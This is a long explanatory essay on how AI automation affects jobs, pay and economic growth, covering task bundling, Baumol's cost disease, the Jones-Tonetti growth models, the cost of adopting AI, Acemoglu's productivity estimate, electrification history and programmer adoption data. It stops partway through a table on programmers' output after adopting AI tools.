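Suppose AI can do all the work of the electricity company's 100 employees except deciding whether to waive late fees, which takes a tenth of their hours. If the company can send every fee dispute to specialists, and the number of disputes doesn't rise, ten people can handle them all. If finding out what happened earlier in the call doubles the time specialists spend on each dispute, the company needs twenty. But if nobody can judge the fee fairly without having talked the customer through the bill, a person has to stay on the whole call, with the AI helping.

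*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) defines a weak bundle as a job that a firm can cheaply split up. In these jobs, AI narrows the work and displaces workers once lower prices no longer attract much more demand. In a strong bundle, where the tasks cannot be moved separately, AI improves the work without replacing the worker. Notes from an event at Princeton, which use radiology as an example, list what holds a bundle together: the need to synchronise actions, knowledge that carries over from one task to another, and results that an employer can measure only jointly.

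*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans 2026) explains when a job's tasks are split between workers. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an expert who also does simple tasks is expensive. Dividing the work saves money, but whoever takes over a task has to reconstruct what the previous person did. Machines with standardised interfaces tend to split jobs, while machines that need the operator's knowledge of the case tend to widen them. Keeping tasks together may also protect only senior workers. A law partner can keep her job because its tasks belong together, while the junior who used to review the documents loses hers.

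AI can make it easier to hand work from one worker to another. Gans shows that AI that only preserves context between workers can change how tasks are divided into jobs without automating any of them. An accurate summary of each call would bring the number of specialists at the electricity company down from twenty toward ten. A job that looks like a strong bundle today may therefore become a weak one even if AI still can't do its hardest task.

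### When good work on one task makes up for another

The O-ring formula is a special case. In most jobs a weak task does some damage without ruining everything, and some jobs consist of tasks that hardly affect each other. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses a more flexible formula for a worker with two tasks:

Y = (½ × (x^ρ + y^ρ))^(1/ρ)

x and y are how well each task gets done, and ρ sets how easily one makes up for the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). When it is below 1, the task done less well limits output. The worker uses a machine only for a task it does better than she does. Her time on each task is fixed, so automating one doesn't give her more time for the other.

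Suppose she does both tasks at a level of 1, and a machine then does x at a level of 4.

| How the tasks combine | Elasticity of substitution | Output after automation (1 before) | Value of a small improvement in the human task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They add up (ρ = 1) | Infinite | 2.5 | 0.5, as before |
| They multiply (ρ close to 0) | 1 | 2 | 1, up from 0.5 |
| The weaker one holds back the other (ρ = −1) | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.28, up from 0.5 |

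The harder it is for one task to make up for the other, the less the machine adds to output and the more the person's skill is worth. If output is just the sum of the two tasks, the machine raises it most but doesn't make her work more valuable.

Much of a call centre's work is close to the additive case, because mishandling one customer's complaint doesn't affect another customer's change of address. For that work, the simple arithmetic, in which automating a quarter of the hours leaves work for 75 people out of 100, is about right, and bottlenecks don't protect workers. The O-ring formula better suits work such as surgery, litigation or software, where several tasks go into one result.

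Even where a job's tasks multiply each other's value, workers may not be good at the tasks they keep. In Freund and Mann's model, from *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2026), automation makes the remaining tasks more important, so the effect on a worker's wage depends on her whole set of skills. They project that moderate exposure to generative AI benefits workers on average. An accountant who is good at spreadsheets but awkward with clients could still lose from a change that helps her colleague.

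### Evidence from how people use AI

Demirer and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of tasks in a job predicts which ones people give to AI. For the tasks in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, they combined ratings of what AI can do with Anthropic's data on what people use its models for. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in sequence. They checked this method against business processes that practitioners had written down in order, and it recovered much of that order.

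In both datasets, the steps that people give to AI are consecutive far more often than would be expected by chance. This may be because neighbouring steps resemble each other, so Demirer and colleagues also compared similar steps in different workflows. They found that a step was more likely to be given to AI when its neighbours were. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, people gave less of the work to AI when the exposed steps were more scattered, a difference that average exposure does not capture. However, the data cover only one stage of AI adoption and cannot show whether people in the scattered workflows were more likely to keep their jobs.

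Freelance markets provide a rougher test, because clients can buy a single task without hiring someone for a whole job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares what people do with ChatGPT with what clients pay freelancers for. Content writing, which clients can easily order by the piece, makes up a large share of ChatGPT use. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, Upwork postings for it fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall. Video and animation, where the client needs a finished production, grew by about a third relative to the marketplace. Of 63 categories of work, 43 followed the same pattern, losing share where ChatGPT use was relatively high or gaining share where it was low.

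Postings that involved AI listed slightly more tasks than others, and combinations of tasks that clients had seldom requested before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher than those of other postings in the same type of work and month. This is consistent with clients building broader jobs around the tasks AI cannot finish. But clients who ask for AI skills may have had larger projects and more money to begin with, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

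## Bottlenecks across the whole economy

An electricity company that lets AI answer every call still needs people to repair its power lines. Similarly, if AI took over some occupations completely, its output would be of limited use without building, nursing, transport and other work that it could not do. Economists developed this argument long before modern AI to explain why concerts and schools keep getting more expensive.

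### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into two sectors. In one, which includes most manufacturing, output per hour of work keeps rising. In the other, which includes teaching and live performance, customers pay for the labour itself, so output per hour hardly changes. Baumol's example was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of work to perform, and the audience would object if the players tried to save time.

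Pay has to rise in both sectors, because musicians and teachers could otherwise leave for better-paid work. If pay and factory productivity both rise by 2 per cent a year, the cost of making a factory product stays the same, while a concert costs 2 per cent more each year. The gap widens as long as factory productivity keeps rising. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

The fate of an expensive activity depends on whether customers keep paying for it. Baumol observed that fine handmade pottery had shrunk to a luxury trade and that large, stately houses had almost stopped being built. But people keep paying for education, so a growing share of the workforce has to move into it. Suppose factories and the stagnant sector each start with half the workers, factory productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, the workforce stays the same size, and people keep buying the two kinds of output in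 the same proportions. After 50 years, 73 per cent of workers are in the stagnant sector, and growth in total output has fallen from 1 per cent a year to about 0.5 per cent. After a century, the figures are 88 per cent and 0.2 per cent. Growth slows because factories employ a shrinking share of workers, even though their productivity is still rising just as fast.

Baumol wanted to explain the rising costs of American cities, and he assumed that everyone who left a factory found work elsewhere. We therefore cannot use his model to predict whether total employment would fall. But *Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* (2022) reports strong support for his prediction that services become steadily more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and adds that a growing economy can afford these services.

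### Adding automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combined Baumol's idea with automation. In their model, the economy's output depends on a large number of tasks. Machines do some and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is constant and below 1, so the scarce ones limit output. The formula is:

Y = (average of Yi^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

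Yi is how much of task i gets done, and σ is the elasticity. This is the formula for the worker with two tasks, applied to a whole economy. If σ is 0.5, it simplifies to:

1/Y = average of 1/Yi

Suppose 100 people each do a different task and produce one unit of it, so that Y is 1. Machines then make half of the tasks free and unlimited. 1/Yi falls to zero for those 50 tasks and stays at 1 for the rest, so the average is one half and output doubles. If a share s of the tasks becomes free, output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level.

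This assumes that the 50 people whose tasks became free do nothing else. If they move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour, and output rises to the square of the first figure.

| Share of tasks that becomes free | Output if displaced workers stay idle (σ = 0.5) | Output if they all move (σ = 0.5) | Output if they stay idle (σ = 0.3) |
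| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.35 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 |

Most of the gain in output comes from automating the last few tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and displaced workers stay idle, automating the first 1 per cent of tasks adds 1 per cent to output, while going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it.

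Real machines cost money, so Aghion and colleagues also worked out how income divides between workers and the owners of machines. Automating more tasks raises the owners' share. But as machines multiply, their products get cheaper and take up less of people's spending, which lowers the owners' share. In one simulation, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The owners' share climbs to about a third and stays there, so workers still earn about two thirds of all income even when they do hardly any of the tasks. Other assumptions about the pace of automation give different results, and Aghion and colleagues wrote that economists did not know enough to choose between them.

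### What cheap computing did

Charles Jones of Stanford, one of the three, has since used computers as his main historical example. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

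Spending on computers followed the pattern Baumol's theory predicts. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the share of US business income paid for the use of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.3, a 10 per cent fall in the price of computing raises its use relative to other things by only about 3 per cent, so its share of spending falls. But the figures date from 2024 and miss much of the recent spending on AI data centres.

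The same reasoning implies a limit on what AI can add by writing software. Software is about 2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy. If software became free and unlimited, the formula implies that GDP would rise by 2 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent with an elasticity of 0.3. These figures cover only current uses of software, so gains from any new task that free software allowed machines to take over would be additional.

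Jones also points out that US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco branch of the US central bank, Jones (2025) suggested that growth would have slowed without each new invention, and that AI may just be the next one. He called this the pessimistic view and said he was more persuaded that AI would change the economy profoundly within 25 years.

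### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Christopher Tonetti built the most detailed model of this kind. In it, a firm switches a task from a person to a machine as soon as the machine costs no more. The firm gains nothing at first but benefits later, because the machine keeps improving and a person doing the task by hand would not.

No official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over and when, so to measure this they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, when labour still received 58 per cent of the income. If the estimates are even roughly right, workers can lose most of the tasks in an economy and still earn most of the income.

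Jones and Tonetti then compared this history with the growth of total factor productivity (output after allowing for the labour and equipment used), which averaged 1.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If firms had kept improving their machines but had given them no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth would have been lost, because the tasks that improved slowly would have limited the gains from better machines.

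The 87 per cent figure depends heavily on the inputs. With an elasticity of 0.1 it falls to 57 per cent, and with 0.5 it rises to 134 per cent, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' minimum lead drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They call their method of measurement "heroic", and their estimates are still changing. Balsinde's summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, puts the share of growth due to automation at around half. The 87 per cent comes from a version they finished six weeks later.

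### A slow path and a fast path

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This loop, which they call a flywheel, speeds up growth for at least 50 years in every version of the model.

On the slow path, AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than they would have been without the speed-up. On the fast path, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Jones raised the 2040 figure to 13 per cent in the slides for a May 2026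 talk.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions: that machines eventually do everything, that 3 per cent of tasks stay with people for ever, and that the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If machines do everything, the equations on the fast path give infinite income before 2060, which means growth beyond anything the model can describe. If 3 per cent of tasks stay with people, growth eventually drops to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their tasks.

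Labour's share of income falls to zero under full automation but approaches 100 per cent if some tasks always require humans. On the slow path, growth looks the same under all three assumptions for the next 75 years, so several decades of GDP figures might not help predict which outcome is coming.

### Pay and jobs when people are the bottleneck

These growth models leave out unemployment. They take the number of workers as given and assume that anyone whose task is automated moves at once to a task that people still do, without retraining, moving house or spending months out of work. Jones told his San Francisco audience that jobs were not what he worked on. Because the models assume high employment, they cannot support a forecast that employment will stay high.

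Bottlenecks also affect pay. Suppose again that there are 100 people, with an elasticity of 0.5 and half the tasks now free. Free products bring in no income, so all the income goes to the 50 people doing the other tasks. Output has doubled and half as many people share it, so each earns four times as much as before, while the displaced 50 earn nothing. If the displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, output rises to four times its original level, and all 100 people earn four times their old pay.

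Workers in bottleneck tasks can gain so much because their work limits how useful everything else is. An engineer's work connecting new buildings to the grid is worth more when the design, paperwork and billing for those buildings cost nothing. Baumol's musicians gain for a simpler reason, since an orchestra has to match what its players could earn elsewhere.

The result depends on people being the only scarce thing left. Jones and Tonetti consider the automation of all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. They assume this work accounts for half of all pay and a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, making it free and unlimited raises GDP by a little under a fifth. The same formula gives the effect on pay if we assume that in-person workers receive another third of GDP, that the owners of existing buildings, machines and land receive the rest, and that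 every worker earned the same at the start.

| | GDP | Pay of each in-person worker | Pay of each former cognitive worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI does all cognitive work, and nobody changes jobs | 119 | 178 | 0 |
| All the cognitive workers move to in-person work | 148 | 37 | 37 |

In the second row, people who already worked in person do very well. In the last row, twice as many in-person workers share the same buildings and tools, so equipment becomes the bottleneck and its owners collect most of the gain. Pay falls so steeply partly because the example allows no new equipment. In reality, firms would build more, and pay would recover as they did, but that could take years.

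Bottleneck workers should therefore gain more when it is harder for others to join them. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including looking after a confused dementia patient at night and rewiring a renovated building. Many displaced office workers could probably learn to do the care work fairly quickly, but an electrician's skills take years to learn, so electricians should keep a pay rise for longer.

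A bottleneck can also be something other than labour. The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. If those hold back growth, the economy expands slowly, but the gains go to landowners and energy producers, and the bottleneck does not protect workers.

Slow growth is therefore a poor argument for slow replacement. In the cognitive example, people who earned half of all wages lose their work while GDP rises by less than a fifth. Coey (2025) makes a related point about cost disease, that overall growth can be stagnant while AI transforms large sectors. Labour's share of income also need not hold up in the way Aghion and colleagues found. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they accumulate data. In that model, the spread of automation outweighs Baumol's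 effect even when tasks are poor substitutes, and the owners' share of income grows.

### The dispute over the elasticity

No one has measured the elasticity of substitution between all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms substitute equipment for labour. A review that pooled many such studies argued for an average of 0.3, while two recent estimates are 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates reflect firms' ability to shift tasks from workers to machines. The elasticity should be lower when the division of tasks is fixed, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits and use 0.3. They cite computers' falling share of income as further evidence that the elasticity is well below 1.

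Small differences in the elasticity have large effects. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19 per cent. The formula gives that answer with an elasticity of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes to the current version of the Jones and Tonetti model. GDP rises by 35 per cent with an elasticity of 0.3, doubles with 0.5, and rises eightfold with 0.75.

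The elasticity also affects whether growth eventually explodes. Under Jones and Tonetti's rule of thumb, growth can settle at a steady rate if a certain number is below 1 and accelerates without limit if it is above 1. For the slow path, that number is almost exactly 1 with an elasticity of 0.3, but rises to 1.3 with an elasticity of 0.5. If the number is only slightly above 1, the acceleration takes many decades.

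Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions whether estimates from the last 40 years or more still apply. Those estimates come from machines that each did one thing, while AI can already move between many kinds of office work. The objection is fair, but it does not provide a better estimate. Ordinary computers were also general-purpose machines, and their share of income still fell for 25 years.

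A low elasticity can also support forecasts of very fast growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that if tasks are poor substitutes, automating the last ones is worth far more than automating the early ones, because it removes the final bottlenecks. If full automation is possible, explosive growth is then hard to avoid near the end. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

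### Robots and automated research

Bayesian Investor thinks that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, and expects robots to match a typical person at general physical labour around the end of this decade. On that view, the economy would be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, more than twice the rate on Jones's fast path. There would still be bottlenecks, such as energy and other physical limits, but few would involve human labour. Bayesian Investor also notes that the data behind the Jones and Tonetti estimates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

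Jones answers forecasts like this with the example of self-driving cars. They completed a desert race organised by the US military's research agency in 2005, but more than 20 years later driverless taxis serve only some cities. Robots are improving quickly in Playground's tests, but they will be able to do any ordinary physical job around 2030 only if they improve as quickly outside the laboratory, which nobody has yet shown.

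Automating research could also speed up the rest of the economy. Aghion and colleagues found that if machines take over only some research tasks and the rest need people, those people become the bottleneck. Under the assumptions they thought most natural, a single round of automation then raises income permanently but its growth rate only temporarily. Growth rises for longer if machines keep taking over more of the research. If they take over all of it, income in the model again becomes infinite in a finite time.

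Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti treat all ideas as one stock, so their model cannot represent AI research that makes AI better at AI research. The model also spreads innovation evenly over tasks, although companies would have a strong incentive to direct it at the bottlenecks. Coey suggests adding a third kind of input, digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI instead of with the population. All three changes would speed up growth, but Coey admits that listing extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

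Aiming innovation at bottlenecks would matter for workers even if growth stayed slow. When a bottleneck raises workers' pay, it also raises the return on automating their work. If care workers' pay doubled, a care robot that had been too expensive would become worth buying.

### Ways round a bottleneck

A new method can sometimes make a bottleneck task unnecessary. Baumol conceded this in 1967 about his own best example, the quintet. Performing it still takes two and a half hours of labor, but one performance can reach millions of listeners through broadcasts and recordings, which are a close substitute for hearing it live.

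Jones and Tonetti deal with this by defining tasks broadly. In their model "till the soil" is one task, which farmers have done by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. A new method counts as an improvement in how machines or people do an old task. They chose not to add new tasks to the list, because in a model of weak links each added task could also hold up production. On their definition a recording is a better way of supplying music, so the model can include it, but only as part of the average pace at which machines improved in the past. That pace is too slow if AI is unusually good at finding ways round bottlenecks.

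Coey suggests that AI might instead make people better at tasks they still do. In the model, either a machine or a person does each task, and a better machine never makes a person better at it. A nurse with an AI system that watches her patients' readings might look after more of them, which would loosen the bottleneck even though the work still needed her.

Bottlenecks are also hard to identify in advance. Baumol thought an activity's technology determined whether its productivity could keep growing, and he classed retailing as stagnant because selling was a service and supermarkets had already made the obvious savings. In the data Jones and Tonetti use, total factor productivity in US retailing grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017, faster than the 1.2 per cent average for private business since 1950.

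## The cost of adopting AI and reorganising work

A machine may be able to do a task well and still cost more than the people who do it now. Besides buying the software, a firm has to connect it to its records, train staff, keep it working, and pay someone to check the results and correct the mistakes. Many of the economists who expected slow replacement did so because they thought these costs would fall gradually.

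### When automating a task pays

A firm that looks only at costs will automate a task if:

W > F/T + M + R + C

W is the yearly pay for the hours the system would save. F is the cost of building and fitting the system, T is the number of years it lasts, M is yearly maintenance, R is the yearly cost of running it, and C is the yearly cost of checking its work and repairing its errors. R and C grow with the amount of work, but F and M are nearly the same whether the system does the work of ten people or ten thousand, so large firms should automate first.

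*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking whether ingredients have spoiled. A camera and a trained image recogniser could do the checking, but would save only about $14,000 in wages a year. The custom-built systems in the study cost $1.765 million to build and about $243,000 a year to maintain. Over a five-year life, with interest at 5 per cent, that comes to roughly $631,000 a year before any spending on data or computing. At that cost, the bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even.

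The bakery has another problem that the formula leaves out. Six per cent of five people's time is less than a third of one job, which is too little for the owner to cut a position. Even a free system would save money only if the bakers used the time for something useful, or if the owner would otherwise have hired someone. A call centre with 100 employees can reduce its wage bill much more easily, because the saved hours add up to whole jobs.

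### The MIT study of computer vision

Svanberg and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made this calculation for one kind of AI across the US economy. They chose computer vision, software that recognises things in images, because researchers already had good models of its cost. From O\*NET, they selected 414 tasks in US businesses outside farming that such software might do, such as inspecting products or interpreting medical scans. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be, and received nine answers per task on average. They used the answers to estimate how much data and computing a system would need to match a competent worker. They then added the engineering costs and compared the total with the pay for that task in firms of different sizes.

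Vision tasks were part of 36 per cent of jobs, but only 8 per cent of jobs had one that was worth automating. The tasks worth automating accounted for 23 per cent of the pay for vision tasks. Because vision tasks make up only 1.6 per cent of US pay, that was 0.4 per cent of all US pay.

| Assumption | Share of vision-task pay worth automating |
| --- | --- |
| Each firm builds its own system at 2023 costs | 23% |
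| The system is worth twice as much to the firm as the worker | 30% |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team does the engineering | 49% |
| One system does each task for the whole country | 88% |

The study also projected how quickly the share would grow. If the total cost of a system halved every year, half of vision-task pay would be worth automating by 2026. If it fell by 10 per cent a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Even in the faster case, automation would remove at most 6 to 8 per cent of vision-task pay in a year. By comparison, about 11 per cent of US private-sector jobs disappeared each year between 2017 and 2019 for all reasons. Svanberg and colleagues concluded that displacement would be "substantial, but also gradual".

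The estimate had weak points even in 2024. About 40 per cent of the tasks needed more than 95 per cent accuracy, which was outside the range of the data behind the cost model. The study also assumed that a system either replaces the worker on a task or does nothing. Because each further gain in accuracy costs much more than the last, a firm might do better to automate the easy cases and leave the hard ones to a person. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examines this choice between partial and full automation for a similar list of about 420 tasks. The tasks vary widely in difficulty. Some involve twenty yes-or-no checks, while a zoologist's classification task involves a single choice among 500 species.

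### What general-purpose models changed

In 2024 Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general-purpose models would replace specialised ones. They expected rising training costs to slow progress, and firms to keep the images needed for training to themselves. One of their cases was a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs, which no general model would have seen. They allowed that language might be different, because language models cope better with unfamiliar settings and firms already hold large stores of text.

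Progress has not slowed, and for much office work a firm no longer has to train its own model. It can often give a general model its product catalogue or rule book along with the question, and the bakery could photograph its flour with a phone. The developer spreads the cost of building the model over all its customers, which brings the calculation close to the table's last row.

Once the cost of building falls, the costs of running and checking matter more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company that did not limit AI use. Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per programmer between July 2025 and April 2026. Each programmer's output of code changes grew by a factor of only about 1.7, so the AI cost of each change rose more than tenfold. At roughly $10,000 a year,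 the tool is still cheap compared with a programmer's salary, but it would be a serious expense for an employer who wanted to replace a call-centre worker.

Failures add to the cost. In the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 per cent of projects, with a budget of up to $150 for each. At that rate, a client who gave it every project could spend as much as $930 for each acceptable result, while the freelancers' work was worth $600 a project on average. The client would also have to work out which results were acceptable. A client who sent it only suitable projects would pay much less. Even if prices did not change, a model that succeeded half the time would cost at most $300 per acceptable result.

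The price of computing falls quite predictably, by 22 per cent a year in the estimate that Svanberg and colleagues used, or about 70 per cent over five years. Nobody has a comparable figure for the cost of checking. As computing becomes a smaller part of the total cost, further price cuts make less difference, and whether automation saves money depends increasingly on the cost of checking.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

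In 2024 Daron Acemoglu used the MIT result to estimate how much AI would add to US productivity over ten years. His article *The simple macroeconomics of AI* applies Hulten's theorem, which implies that AI raises total factor productivity by the affected tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu took the share of tasks exposed to AI as about 20 per cent. He multiplied it by the 23 per cent from the MIT study, on the assumption that firms would automate only what paid, which left 4.6 per cent of the economy. The published result is a gain of no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, so the average cost saving must be about 14 per cent:

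0.20 × 0.23 × 0.143 = 0.0066

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.07 per cent a year, compared with average productivity growth of 1.2 per cent a year since 1950. He thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn.

The three numbers multiply, so doubling any of them doubles the answer. The next table changes them one at a time and then together. The 49 and 88 per cent come from the MIT study. Svanberg and colleagues quote the 50 per cent, which is an estimate of the share of tasks that language models could at least partly automate. The doubled cost saving is only an illustration.

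| Change | Exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.66% |
| Cheap, simple systems | 20% | 49% | 14% | 1.4% |
| One system serves everyone | 20% | 88% | 14% | 2.5% |
| More tasks exposed | 50% | 23% | 14% | 1.65% |
| Cost saving doubles | 20% | 23% | 29% | 1.3% |
| One system, more tasks and double the saving | 50% | 88% | 29% | 12.6% |

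The 23 per cent figure most needs replacing, because it describes custom-built vision systems at 2023 costs and Acemoglu applied it to language models over a decade. Raising it to 88 per cent would still give a gain of only about 0.25 per cent a year. Only a large increase in all three inputs roughly doubles the historical growth rate, and the last row probably overstates the gain. Its 50 per cent figure includes tasks that AI could do only in part, and Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes, because larger ones are limited by the economy-wide bottlenecks that Baumol described.

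The definition of exposure also matters. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to newer studies and counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half its activities.

The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that the estimate leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. It covers savings on existing tasks, so it would miss new products or faster scientific research. This is a good reason not to treat 0.66 per cent as a ceiling on AI's total effect. The figure is also not a forecast of job losses, because it counts tasks that AI speeds up and tasks that AI takes over in the same way.

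### Electric motors and old factories

Economists had a historical reason to expect a delay even where a new machine was clearly better. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David answered by comparing computers to electric power.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the whole shaft turned even when only one machine was in use. The first owners to adopt electricity mostly replaced the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. Much larger gains came with "unit drive", a separate motor for each machine, which let owners arrange machines in the order the work required. Devine (1983) concluded in *From Shafts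 to Wires* that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output from the same workers and equipment.

Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, reports that electricity's share of the power used in US manufacturing rose from 10 per cent in 1900 to 80 per cent in 1930. By then electric motors had been available to factories for more than 40 years. David, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, explained the delay by saying that it was unprofitable to replace steam-powered plants that still worked. Owners of these plants compared the full price of a new plant with only the running costs of the old one, so many waited until the old one wore out.

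Damron's own evidence comes from individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output compared with those that did not. Average wages also rose, although the effects on workers were mixed. Individual firms therefore benefited while many others had yet to switch. Some critics thought the spread of electricity had little in common with that of computers, and David later published further evidence against that view.

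### The productivity J-curve

Electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, meaning they are useful almost everywhere, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that such technologies can make productivity look worse at first and better later, because official statistics miss much of the investment the technologies require.

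Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. It buys an AI system and assigns ten of them to redesign procedures, train colleagues and clean up records. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The ten have developed a better way of working, but productivity statistics do not include it in output. Later all 100 return to production with the new procedures and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 90 to 120, although some of the extra output is a return on the earlier investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

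Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden investment from share prices. If a firm's market value is much higher than its recorded assets, and the gap grows with the firm's spending on computers or software, they infer that the firm has also built up skills and procedures missing from its accounts. In the version published in 2021, adjusting for the hidden investment that accompanies computer hardware and software puts US productivity 15.9 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2017. They found the corresponding effect for AI to be "small but growing".

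Share prices are an imperfect guide because investors also pay more for firms that face little competition. A few years of disappointing productivity cannot confirm the theory either, since we would also expect them if Robert Gordon's sceptical view of digital technology were right.

The J-curve could also delay job losses. During the dip, firms need their existing staff to keep the business running and extra hours of work to reorganise it. Employment could hold up for that reason alone, then fall once the new procedures work.

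### Adoption in late 2026

By late 2026 AI use was widespread but mostly light. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. An earlier survey that Svanberg and colleagues cite found that fewer than 6 per cent of firms used AI-related technologies, and these were mostly large firms. The surveys count different things, so the comparison is rough.

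A Gallup survey of workers, reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that in the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it every day. The first figure includes people who only occasionally ask a chatbot for help with a task such as writing a letter, and such occasional use does not displace workers.

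The effect on profits is smaller still. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit four years after ChatGPT, and the share had stopped rising. Adoption by a quarter of firms is fairly rapid by historical standards, but few firms seem to have reorganised their work around the technology.

### Programmers who write more code than they ship

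Programmers have gone furthest in using AI, so their work gives the best evidence of what happens after adoption. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compares each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier.

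Their data cover several stages of software development. A programmer writes lines of code and saves related changes together as a "commit". A "pull request" asks colleagues to review a set of changes and add it to the shared code. The last stage is a "release", a numbered version that people can install. The table shows the increase at each stage about five to seven months after a developer adopted a tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, and interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer.

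| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

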